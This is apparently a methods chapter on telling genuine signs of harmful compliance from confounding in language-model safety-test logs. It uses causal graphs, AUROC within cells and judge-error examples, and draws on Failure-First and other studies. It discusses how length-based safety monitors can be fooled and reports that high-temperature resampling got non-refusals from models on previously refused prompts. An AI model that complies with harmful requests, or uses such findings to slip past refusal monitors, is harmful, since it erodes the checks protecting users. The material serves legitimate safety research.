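# Telling real signs of harmful compliance from confounding in language model logs

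## The records, the suspected signals and the claims made about them

To learn how a language model responds to requests for harmful help, testers send it many such requests and store each answer with its length, timing and other details. A judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) then labels the answer. An answer that gives the requested harmful help is called *harmful compliance*, and one that withholds it is called a *refusal*.

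In many of these logs, compliant responses are longer than refusals on average, take more time to arrive and follow more written reasoning. Counting tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, costs almost nothing, while a good judge costs money and still makes mistakes, so length may be a cheap way to flag harmful compliance. But the difference in length may also arise only because the models that comply write longer responses in general than the models that refuse. In that case, the length of a response reveals little beyond which model wrote it.

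A *correlate* is a logged quantity that differs on average between compliance and refusal. An *indicator* is a correlate that still separates compliance from refusal when the prompt, model and provider stay the same. A provider is a service that runs a model and returns its output, and several providers may run the same model.

### One record, field by field

Real logging systems store fields similar to those in the invented record below. *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for the log format of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists an identifier, an attempt number, the input, the output, the scores, the token usage, two durations, any error and any limit that stopped the run. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models at many providers, also stores the provider's name and the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports.

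| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | March run B | The batch of tests that produced the record |
| Source dataset | public set 7 | The collection that supplied the prompt |
| Prompt | p-0417 | One request for harmful help |
| Model | model A | The model that answered |
| Provider | provider X | The service that ran model A |
| Settings | temperature 0.7, at most 2,048 output tokens | How random the output is, and where the provider cuts it off |
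| Attempt | 3 of 10 | The same prompt went to the same model ten times |
| Reasoning tokens | 640 | *Reasoning volume*: tokens the model generated as reasoning before its visible answer |
| Response tokens | 910 | Length of the visible answer |
| Generation time | 29.8 s | Time the model spent producing tokens |
| Total time | 31.4 s | Generation plus queueing, network and other waits |
| Finish reason | stop | The model ended the answer by itself |
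| Error | none | No failure interrupted the call |
| Judge | model judge J, rubric 2 | Who labelled the response, and by which instructions |
| Label | compliance | The judge's decision |

All records with the same prompt, model and provider form a *cell*. The other nine attempts at p-0417 by model A on provider X are in the same cell as this one.

Several of these fields need careful interpretation. A finish reason of "length" instead of "stop" means the cap ended the answer, so the token count shows the cap rather than where the model would have stopped. The two durations can differ widely when a provider is busy. In the Institute's format, the total time covers the whole run, while the working time leaves out most of the waiting for retries and rate limits. The label is the least objective field because it is a decision rather than a measurement. *Log analysis is necessary for credible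 evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing the judge's input, rubric and decision next to the response, since randomness in the judge and brittle matching rules can produce a misleading score even when the behaviour is clear.

### How pooled datasets arise

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes exploratory analysis, which uses existing logs, from hypothesis-driven analysis, which uses logs created to answer a specific question. Work on length and latency in safety logs is mostly exploratory, so it relies on prompts that were not chosen to make comparisons of response length fair.

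A *pooled dataset* contains records from several models, providers or campaigns that are analysed together. Suppose a team tests ten small models in February with 200 old public prompts, on its own machines, and labels the answers by keyword. In March it sends fifty new prompts to five commercial models through outside providers and uses a model judge to label the answers. If an analyst later combines both campaigns in one table, the prompts, models, providers, dates and labelling method all change together between the two halves. Any quantity that is higher in the half with more compliances will then correlate with compliance.

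The differences between sources can be large. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered evaluation results for 22,235 models and found 31 reporting formats. LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because two groups used different evaluation software. They also warn that the same model weights can give different results on different providers, which is why their record format has a field for how the tester accessed the model.

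### The Failure-First corpus

Failure-First, a research practice that tests AI systems with adversarial prompts, is a good case to examine, mainly because its own reports reach conflicting conclusions. They also give different sizes for its corpus. Its report on response length lists 132,416 results from 236 models, while Failure-First's *Corpus Pattern Mining* lists the same number of results but 190 models. Wedd (2026), in *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026*, gives 135,305 results and 231 models, and Failure-First's *How AI systems fail* gives both 190 and 258 models on one page. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a model. In a model-by-model check of the length result, Failure-First lists Llama 70B and its free version as two models.

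The corpus is a database of linked tables. Each result is linked to an evaluation run and a prompt. The run is linked to a model and the prompt to one of 28 source datasets, so an analyst can recover the prompt and the model behind a record. Far fewer records include the correlates. The main length analysis uses the 1,751 records with token counts, about 1.3% of the corpus. *Corpus Pattern Mining* has durations for 3,972 records and reasoning tokens for 958. These records were used because they had the necessary fields, not chosen at random, so they may not resemble the rest.

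The database labels each response with a model judge's verdict if there is one, and otherwise with a verdict from keyword and pattern rules. Wedd reports that models graded 53,831 results, roughly 40% of the corpus, so any labels for the rest can only come from the rules. The model judges are one main grader and three secondary ones. Their possible verdicts include partial compliance and a category for responses that are worded as refusals but still contain the harmful content. The length analysis keeps only plain compliance and plain refusal.

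Failure-First's *Reasoning models think themselves into trouble*, an article based on an earlier and smaller version of the corpus, states all three claims together:

- Compliant responses are longer than refusals.
- Compliant responses take more time than refusals.
- Models generate more reasoning before they comply than before they refuse.

The project's own length report later contradicted the claim about reasoning.

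### Some causal vocabulary

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In a log, a common confounder is which model wrote the answer. If model A writes at length and complies with most requests, while model B is brief and refuses most of them, length and compliance will correlate in the pooled data even when length doesn't help predict either model's next answer. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from routing, where software decides which model receives each query. If the larger model receives harder queries, comparing averages can make it look worse simply because of that difference in difficulty.

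A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Writing out instructions takes more tokens than declining, and more tokens take longer to generate, so response length mediates the effect of compliance on latency.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and selecting data on it can distort the association between them. For example, a testing script might discard every call that lasts more than sixty seconds. A call can last that long because the provider had a queue or because the answer was long. Among the remaining calls, those that waited in a long queue must have had short answers, so queueing time and answer length are negatively correlated in the stored log even if they were unrelated across all the calls sent.

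Observing a value also differs from setting it. An analyst may observe in the log that slow responses are more often compliant. But if someone set latency by holding every finished response for ten seconds before delivering it, the compliance rate could not change, however strong the correlation, because the text would already be complete. Frauen and colleagues use the standard notation for this distinction, in which $Y$ is the outcome that occurred and $Y(a)$ is the outcome that would have occurred had someone set the system to $a$.

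Studies throughout the literature measure prediction with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen compliance scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal, with ties counting half. Suppose responses are scored by length, and there are two compliances of 900 and 400 tokens and three refusals of 300, 400 and 600. The 900-token compliance is longer than all three refusals, while the 400-token one is longer than one, equal to one and shorter than one. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 out of 6 pairs, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so the AUROC stays the same if every response doubles in length.

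### Four claims behind the word "signal"

The claim that length signals compliance could mean at least four things. Writing down an *estimand* for each before choosing a method helps keep them apart. An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, in safety testing generally, two observed rates are only estimates, and comparing them makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. They liken the mistake to comparing a three-year survival rate under one treatment with a two-year rate under another.

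Let $Y_i$ be 1 if record $i$ is a compliance and 0 if it is a refusal, let $S_i$ be the correlate (such as length), and let $c_i$ be the record's cell.

**The pool claim.** Length predicts the label in this particular collection of records. Its estimand is the ordinary AUROC over the pool:

$$\theta_{\text{pool}} = \Pr(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_i = S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

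This is how often a compliance is longer than a refusal when each can come from anywhere in the pool. Measuring it takes only the records and trustworthy labels. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, a claim about this frequency is descriptive, meaning it is true or false of the records at hand.

**The cell claim.** Among responses of one model to one prompt, through one provider, the compliances tend to be longer. The formula gains a single condition:

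$$\theta_{\text{cell}} = \Pr(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0, c_i = c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_i = S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0, c_i = c_j)$$

Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of whether early reasoning predicts correct answers in mathematics, that a score depending only on the cell has a within-cell AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give a small example from programming agents in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs themselves gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its pooled AUROC is 0.900,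 although its AUROC within either task is 0.500.

Testing the cell claim requires some cells that contain both labels, so a log with only one attempt per cell cannot be used. If a model complies with a prompt with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both outcomes in $r$ independent attempts is $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For a compliance rate of 5% and five attempts, this is about 0.23, so most such cells would contribute nothing to the test.

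**The transfer claim.** Length will predict compliance for models and prompts that nobody has tested yet. Let $g$ be a scoring rule fixed on the old records, and let $Q$ be the distribution of records the monitor will meet, all from new models and new prompts:

$$\theta_{\text{transfer}} = \Pr\nolimits_Q(g(S_i) > g(S_j) \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\nolimits_Q(g(S_i) = g(S_j) \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0)$$

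This is the AUROC that the old rule would reach on the new traffic. To estimate it, an analyst has to hold out whole models and whole prompts, because holding out random records leaves other attempts at the same prompt in the data used to build the rule. The analyst also has to define $Q$. Nobody can sample from "all future models", so the claim usually covers only a certain kind of model responding to a certain kind of prompt. Even with a good AUROC, a fixed cutoff in tokens may fail on a new model that writes everything at twice the length.

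**The causal claim.** Changing the length would change whether the model complies. For two values $s$ and $s'$ the estimand is

$$\theta_{\text{cause}} = \mathbb{E}[Y(s') - Y(s)],$$

the compliance rate if someone set the correlate to $s'$, minus the rate if someone set it to $s$. An experiment that assigns the value at random is the best evidence; otherwise a log has to come with assumptions strong enough to stand in for one. The claim is also incomplete until somebody says how to do the setting. A tester can shorten responses with a hard cap, by instructing the model to be brief, or by drawing several responses and keeping the shortest. A cap cuts off a text the model had already begun, whereas an instruction changes the prompt. There is no reason to expect the same effect from each.

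None of the first three claims guarantees either of the others. Suppose model A almost always complies, and writes refusals of 300 tokens and compliances of 500. Model B almost always refuses, and writes refusals of 900 tokens and compliances of 1,100. Compliances are longer than refusals within each model, but shorter on average when the logs are pooled, because most compliances come from model A and most refusals from model B.

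The Failure-First reports shift among all of these claims. The AUROC in the length report estimates $\theta_{\text{pool}}$, but the same report makes the transfer claim when it calls its detector "model-agnostic". The model-by-model check holds the model fixed but lets the prompt vary, so it comes closer to the cell claim but doesn't establish it. The article on reasoning models suggests that a model can reason itself into compliance, which is a causal claim. The article is right to call this a hypothesis that is not yet proven, since averages from a pooled log are evidence for the pool claim and little else.

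### An indicator need not be a cause

A correlate can satisfy the cell claim and still have no effect on compliance. Response length is the obvious candidate. A model that gives detailed help has to write it out, while a model that refuses can stop after a sentence. Length therefore indicates compliance because the decision to comply affects length. Capping responses at fifty tokens might reduce the harm by cutting the help short, but it would not make the model more likely to refuse.

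A monitor only has to tell compliances from refusals, and a consequence of complying can do that as well as a cause, or better. Whether the quantity is a cause or a consequence matters to someone who wants to change it, such as a developer who plans to shorten a model's reasoning in the hope of fewer compliances. That plan depends on $\theta_{\text{cause}}$, and a high AUROC of any kind does not support it.

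### What the monitor already knows

Which AUROC a monitor should care about depends on the information it has before it looks at the correlate. A company that runs one model knows which model wrote the response. If length does well in a pool only because some models are both wordy and compliant, the company gains nothing from it, since its model is the same in every record. One can write this into the estimand. Let $K_i$ stand for everything the monitor already knows about record $i$, and compare only records on which that knowledge agrees:

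$$\theta_K = \Pr(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0, K_i = K_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_i = S_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0, K_i = K_j)$$

This is $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ if the monitor has no prior knowledge, and $\theta_{\text{cell}}$ if it knows the prompt, the model and the provider. The single-model company falls between the two if it looks at lengths without reading prompts, because length might then usefully flag a risky prompt. But most operators can read the prompt, so for them the cell comparison is the fairer test of what length adds.

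Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues make the same distinction for programming agents. Knowing that a task is hard helps to decide where to use computing power, but deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires information about that run. A pooled AUROC can be good evidence for the first decision and nearly worthless for the second. In safety monitoring, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests scores for spotting deceptive answers under several conditions, some of which tell the model to give false content. For one model and dataset, a score's AUROC is 0.732 within the conditions without such an instruction and 0.793 when all the conditions are pooled. The study warns that the pooled figure partly measures which prompt produced the response, and a monitor that can read the prompt doesn't need a score for that.

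### Identifying an effect and estimating it

A log's size often cannot make up for its untidiness. Frauen and colleagues explain why by separating two problems. *Identification* is the problem of whether the data, together with explicit assumptions, determine the quantity of interest at all. *Estimation* is the problem of how precisely we can calculate that quantity from a finite amount of data. More records of the same kind help with estimation but not with identification.

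Their example is a model judge with a bias towards long responses and no unbiased human labels to check it against. The true effect of a design change is then not identifiable from the judge's scores, and judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. Suppose 20% of both short and long responses are true compliances, so length is unrelated to compliance. The judge labels every compliance correctly but mislabels 5% of short refusals and 25% of long ones as compliances. It therefore labels 24% of short responses (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) and 40% of long ones (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) as compliant, a gap of 16 percentage points when the true gap is zero. With 100 records in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 ± 13 points. With 10,000 in each, it narrows to 16 ± 1.3 but is still centred on the wrong value.

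Frauen and colleagues name three assumptions that causal conclusions often depend on: that the logged context is enough to remove confounding, that the missing labels are ignorable, and that the judge's score is a valid stand-in for the outcome of interest. All three are in doubt for a pooled safety log. Without an experiment, the causal claim needs all of them. The cell claim needs less, because comparing records within a cell removes differences between prompts, models and providers by design. It still depends on the labels and on which records are missing.

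The Failure-First corpus grew from 18,723 results in the article on reasoning models to more than 132,000 in the later reports. The earlier version had 2,628 results with token counts, so most of the growth seems to have come from records without them. Even if every new record had included token counts, the growth would have narrowed the intervals around the pooled averages without changing which prompts went to which models or which judge labelled them.

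## Drawing the causal graph of a logged response

To know which comparisons are fair, an analyst first has to decide what affects what when a model answers a prompt. A *causal graph* is a diagram of those decisions, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no path of arrows from a variable back to itself. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) interprets the arrows to mean that each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and that the disturbances of different variables are independent. If something outside the diagram affects two of its variables, their disturbances are not independent, so the analyst has to add that factor to the diagram even if nobody measured it.

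An arrow means only that an effect is possible. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption because it means there is no direct effect at all, as Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics*. When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow.

### The arrows and the reasons for them

| Variable | Direct causes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test campaign | none | The graph starts from the team's plan |
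| Prompt, model, provider, settings | campaign | The team chooses all four for each campaign |
| Prompt tokens | prompt, model | Models split the same text into tokens differently |
| Provider load | campaign, provider | Campaigns run at certain hours, and providers differ in capacity |
| Early leaning (unlogged) | prompt, model, provider, settings | These determine how likely each opening is |
| Reasoning volume | prompt, model, provider, settings, early leaning | Some requests and models lead to more reasoning, and a model that starts to refuse may reason less |
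| Compliance | prompt, model, provider, settings, early leaning, reasoning volume | Models refuse some requests more than others, and reasoning can change the outcome |
| Response length | prompt, model, provider, settings, reasoning volume, compliance | Help takes more tokens than declining, and reasoning can use up a shared token cap |
| Latency | prompt tokens, reasoning volume, response length, model, provider, load | The provider has to read the prompt and generate every token, and may first make the request wait |
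| Judge's label | compliance, response length, prompt, campaign | Judges look for compliance, may favour long answers, and change between campaigns |
| Record kept | campaign, provider, latency, label | Timeouts remove slow calls, analysts drop unclear labels, and some providers return no token counts |

Settings can affect compliance a good deal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 2.0, seven models still refused, on average, 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. But when a model answered each of those prompts ten times, 14.5% to 38.2% of them, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Records with different settings therefore belong in different cells, even if the prompt, model and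 provider are the same.

The provider also affects the response itself. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, describe how providers of the same open model differ in numerical precision, safety wrappers and speed. The model name in the log may also be wrong, because a provider may run an older version or a cheaper substitute under that name (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026). *KBF* (2026) audited eleven platforms that relay requests to well-known models and found 12 of 42 endpoints inconsistent with the model they advertised. In Failure-First's model-by-model check, the median compliance from Llama 70B was 3.27 times as long as the median refusal on the paid endpoint but only 1.08 times as long on the free one. The provider may have caused this difference, but the two endpoints may also have received different prompts.

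*Early leaning* here means the direction, towards complying or refusing, that the text has taken by the end of its opening. Two attempts in the same cell with the same settings start from essentially the same computation, so they can hardly lean different ways before the first token. The random choice of the first few tokens can then separate them. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that for some prompts a slightly different first sentence of reasoning was enough to turn refusal into compliance. Logs have no field for early leaning, but the graph must include it because it may affect both reasoning volume and compliance.

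### Chains, forks and colliders

A *path* is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An association can flow along an open path but not along a blocked one. Each variable in the middle of a path has one of three roles:

- In a **chain**, such as compliance → response length → latency, association flows until the analyst holds the middle variable fixed.
- In a **fork**, such as response length ← model → compliance, it also flows until the analyst holds the middle variable fixed.
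- In a **collider**, such as response length → latency ← provider load, nothing flows at first. Holding latency fixed opens the path.

A *descendant* of a variable is any variable reachable from it by following the arrows forwards. Holding a collider's descendant fixed also opens the path, at least partly. This complicates log analysis because "record kept" is a descendant of latency and is fixed at "yes" in every stored record.

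In Pearl's exact rule, a set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path has at least one chain or fork whose middle variable is in $Z$, or at least one collider that is outside $Z$ and has no descendant in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent when $Z$ is held fixed.

### The back-door criterion

Suppose an analyst wants the effect of $X$ on $Y$, where $Y$ now stands for any outcome. A set $Z$ satisfies the *back-door criterion* if both of these conditions hold:

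1. $Z$ contains no descendant of $X$.
2. $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow pointing into $X$.

Paths with an arrow into $X$ enter it "through the back door" and carry association that $X$ did not cause. Pearl proves that if $Z$ meets both conditions, the effect is identifiable and equals

$$\Pr(Y(x) = y) = \sum_z \Pr(Y = y \mid X = x, Z = z)\,\Pr(Z = z).$$

The analyst calculates the result separately for each value of $Z$, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole log. The same formula works for averages such as mean length.

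In this version of the earlier example, the brief, compliant model A and the wordy, refusing model B have 100 records each. Model A complies in 90, and its compliances are 500 tokens long and its refusals 300. Model B complies in 10, and its compliances are 1,100 tokens long and its refusals 900. When the records are pooled, compliances average 560 tokens and refusals 840, so complying seems to shorten a response by 280 tokens. The formula instead gives each model half the weight among both compliances and refusals. Compliances then average 800 tokens (0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 1,100) and refusals 600, which correctly shows that complying adds 200 tokens. If model A had never refused, the formula would have had no refusal length for it.

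Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of adjustment when studying code written by GPT-3 in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*. Larger prompts seemed to improve the code, but no significant effect remained after they adjusted for the code's length, complexity and number of identifiers.

### Applying the criterion to each correlate

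To estimate the effect of compliance on response length, the analyst has to hold prompt, model, provider and settings fixed, because they affect both. If the model reasons before answering, reasoning volume has to be held fixed too, because it can affect compliance and also use up tokens that the answer needed. Early leaning has no direct arrow to length, so these adjustments also block the back-door paths through it. For a model that doesn't reason, comparing responses within a cell at the same settings is enough.

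Compliance also affects latency, but the graph has no direct arrow between them. According to Li and colleagues, end-to-end latency depends on input length, output length, queueing, batching and network delay. None of these depends on whether the text is harmful, so compliance should affect latency only through the token counts. If so, among responses with equal token counts (prompt, reasoning and answer), from the same model and provider under the same load, latency should carry no further information about compliance. If it does, the graph is missing an arrow. For example, some providers have a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. This speeds up very predictable text such as stock refusals, so a refusal can take less time than a compliant response with the same token counts.

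Reasoning comes before the answer, so the causal direction reverses, and the question is whether more reasoning makes compliance more likely. Holding prompt, model, provider and settings fixed still leaves the path reasoning volume ← the model's early leaning → compliance. Suppose that in one attempt the model starts by treating the request as a problem to solve, reasons at length and complies, while in another it starts by noting that the request is harmful, reasons briefly and refuses. Reasoning volume would then differ between compliances and refusals within the cell, even if changing the amount of reasoning had no effect on the answer. Reasoning volume could still be a useful indicator of compliance.

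| Correlate | Adjust for | Never adjust for | What stays unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (effect of compliance on it) | Prompt, model, provider, settings, and reasoning volume if the model reasons | Latency, or whether the record was kept | The true difference, if the judge's errors depend on length |
| Latency (effect of compliance on it) | The same as for length; load is optional | Response length, unless the question is what latency adds to it; whether the record was kept | What latency adds to the token counts, if nobody logged the load |
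| Reasoning volume (its effect on compliance) | Prompt, model, provider, settings, and early leaning, which the log lacks | Response length, latency, or whether the record was kept | The effect itself |

Adjusting for load is optional because in this graph load affects latency but not compliance. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) shows that adjusting for such a variable leaves the estimate unbiased and can make it more precise. The rule against adjusting for "record kept" is harder to follow, since a log contains only kept records. Daniel, Kenward and colleagues extend the back-door criterion to incomplete data, but the assumptions about why records are missing can't be tested from the data.

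### A wrong adjustment in numbers

An analyst who adjusts for every available field, to be careful, can create a correlation that was not there. Here are 400 invented records from one cell, in which reasoning volume has no relation to compliance:

| | Slow, complied | Slow, refused | Fast, complied | Fast, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Short reasoning | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

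The compliance rate is 50% after both long and short reasoning. The analyst then tries to control for latency by looking at slow and fast responses separately. Among the slow responses, the rate is 64% after long reasoning (90 of 140) and 83% after short reasoning (50 of 60). Among the fast ones, it is 17% after long reasoning and 36% after short reasoning. In both groups, long reasoning seems to lower compliance by 19 percentage points.

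Latency is a collider here, because long reasoning and long compliant answers both make a response slow. If a response was slow despite short reasoning, the model probably wrote out an answer. Cinelli and colleagues suggest that collider bias also explains an old puzzle in epidemiology. Infants of smokers have higher mortality overall, but lower mortality when only infants with low birth weight are compared. If a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

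Adjusting for a mediator hides a real effect. If compliances take twenty seconds longer only because they contain more tokens, an analyst who compares compliances and refusals of equal length will find that they take equally long and wrongly conclude that complying doesn't slow a response. Failure-First's *Corpus Pattern Mining* recommends holding response length constant to isolate the latency signal. That comparison tests whether latency helps distinguish compliances from refusals once length is accounted for, but it doesn't measure how much longer compliances take.

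### The objection that text appears one token at a time

A model produces one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the text. It doesn't first comply and then choose a length. Compliance and length both describe the finished sequence, so it may seem odd to draw a causal arrow from compliance to length.

The objection is right about the finished text, but an analyst can answer it by *unrolling* the graph, which means drawing a separate variable for each step in time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a causal model of this kind. For a given model and settings, each token $x_t$ is a function of the prompt, the earlier tokens and a random draw $u_t$:

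$$x_t = f(\text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The text up to token $t$ may already contain the start of the requested help or of a refusal, and this affects the chance that the next token is the end marker. Suppose a response that has begun to refuse has a 1 in 50 chance of ending at each further token, while one that has begun to help has a 1 in 500 chance. Refusals will then run for about 50 more tokens on average, and compliant responses for about 500. The arrow from compliance to length in the smaller graph represents this effect accumulated over many tokens. An experimenter can test the effect by writing the opening words for the model and measuring the length of the continuation.

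Unrolling also shows that length can affect compliance. If a token cap ends a response before it reaches the harmful part, the response doesn't count as compliance. Drawing arrows in both directions between compliance and length would create a cycle, which a causal graph doesn't allow. The unrolled graph avoids this because every arrow points forward in time. The smaller graph is therefore acceptable only if most responses end before reaching the cap. Setting a high cap from the start is better than dropping capped responses afterwards, which would mostly remove long ones.

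The more detailed graph requires someone to label unfinished text, but most logs have only one label per response. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) offers 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level labels assigned by a simple heuristic. A monitor trained on them did about as well as detectors that read the whole response, though it read only the first 18% on average. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) instead applies classifiers trained on full responses to partial ones. This avoids special training, but the classifiers may do worse on partial responses because they weren't trained on them.

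The analyst also has to choose where in the response to label the text. Howard and colleagues note that a few tokens are usually enough to recognise a refusal, so an early point such as token 30 may work for models that answer directly. But a comparison at token 30 leaves out responses that have already ended, including the shortest refusals, which contribute most to the difference in length.

Working out what a particular response would have been with a different opening requires a further assumption about how the random draws carry over from one text to the other. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* warns that the answer may be unidentifiable without one. Under one common choice, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the tokens that the model actually produced always become more probable in the imagined text. Average effects don't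 require this assumption, because an experimenter can sample many new continuations.

### How the graph can be wrong, and how to test it

A graph drawn from general knowledge can lack a common cause or an arrow, or have an arrow pointing the wrong way. Suppose a provider switches to a smaller version of a model whenever load is high. Load then affects compliance as well as latency, and an analyst who treated adjusting for load as optional and skipped it gets a biased estimate.

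Data can expose some of these errors. Pearl explains that a single causal assumption usually can't be tested, but all the assumptions together often imply that certain variables are independent once others are held fixed. In this graph, the campaign has no direct arrow to response length. If a team sends the same prompt to the same model through the same provider with the same settings in February and again in March, the response lengths should have the same distribution, provided the two campaigns didn't drop different kinds of records.

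This test would help with a case in Failure-First's corpus. Failure-First reports that a small DeepSeek model complied, by a broad count, with 88.7% and 100% of prompts on two dates in February but only 59.4% on 15 March. It suggests that the mix of prompts, the model weights, or the grading may have changed. The graph allows for changes in prompts and grading, because it already has arrows from the campaign to the prompts and to the label. But it would be wrong if the weights had changed under the same model name. If response lengths also changed on prompts used in both months, grading could not be the explanation, because a judge doesn't affect response length.

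The number of tests is usually manageable. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example graph that implies 35,787 independences, of which only 11 need testing because they imply the rest. Many log fields, such as model, provider and label, are categorical, and *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences* (2022) provides a test for categorical data.

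Deciding how many failed tests are too many is harder. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) note that no general test of conditional independence has a known false-alarm rate for every kind of data. In their simulations, the rate also depended on how many variables the test held fixed. They therefore compare the graph with copies of itself with the variable names shuffled at random. If many shuffled copies fail as few tests as the original, the graph is no better than chance. Many graphs from experts and algorithms fail even this check.

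Beating shuffled copies of the graph is weaker evidence when the graph describes a logged response. The prompt comes before the answer and the answer before the label, so a graph that gets this order right will probably beat most shuffled copies even if it is wrong about a disputed arrow. Testing the independences that the analysis relies on, such as the one between latency and compliance given token counts and load, is more informative.

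No such test can settle whether early leaning belongs in the graph. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a causal graph program, explains that the program lists only implications that involve no unobserved variable. Reasoning volume and compliance already have an arrow between them, so adding a hidden common cause of both changes none of the independences among the logged variables. Graphs with and without early leaning therefore fit the log equally well, but the effect of reasoning on compliance can be identified from the log only under the graph without it.

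## Checking the labels and the missing records

A judge that mislabels long refusals as compliance can make length appear related to compliance in a log where the two are unrelated, as an earlier example showed. Holding the prompt, model and provider fixed doesn't remove this false signal, because the judge makes the same errors within each combination of the three. Dropped records can have the same effect. An analyst should therefore check the labels and look for missing records before comparing lengths.

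### A length signal from nothing

Suppose a model complies with half of all requests, half of its responses are long, and length has nothing to do with compliance. As in the earlier example, the judge wrongly flags 5% of short refusals and 25% of long ones as compliance, but now it also misses 10% of compliances at either length. The labelled compliance rates are then

$$\text{short: } 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475, \qquad \text{long: } 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.575.$$

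The odds of a compliance label (labelled compliances divided by labelled refusals) are 0.90 for short responses and 1.35 for long ones, an odds ratio of about 1.5. The AUROC of length is 0.55 instead of 0.5.

The missed compliances don't contribute to the gap, because the judge misses equally many at both lengths. If $p$ is the true compliance rate and $f$ is the share of refusals the judge mislabels as compliance, the gap is $(1-p)(f_{\text{long}} - f_{\text{short}})$. The gap grows as compliance becomes rarer, because there are more refusals to mislabel. If the model complied with only 5% of requests, the same judge would label 9.3% of short responses and 28.3% of long ones as compliance, an odds ratio of 3.9. Models that refuse almost everything are therefore the most likely to show a false length signal.

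### What studies of judges have found

Much of the evidence on label reliability comes from having two judges label the same responses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected about 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models. Two model judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on how often it complied harmfully (0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%.

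The disagreements were mostly about borderline responses, such as those that give indirect help or begin with a safety warning. These are probably longer than plain refusals, since they contain both a warning and some content. If so, how a judge labels them would affect any comparison of lengths.

One of the two researchers also read 50 responses on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges gave different labels each time, the researcher could agree with at most one of them on each response, so the two counts couldn't total more than 50. The check may have treated refusals and safe compliance as the same answer. It doesn't show which judge is better at recognising harmful compliance.

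Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two widely used safety judges on 5,269,564 responses from 25 models. One judge defines success more strictly and, as expected, gave lower harmful compliance rates. But the difference between the judges varied by up to 24% across models and 25% across types of attack. Such variation can create a length signal in pooled data even if neither judge is sensitive to length. This can happen if a judge wrongly flags more of one model's refusals and that model also writes longer responses than the others.

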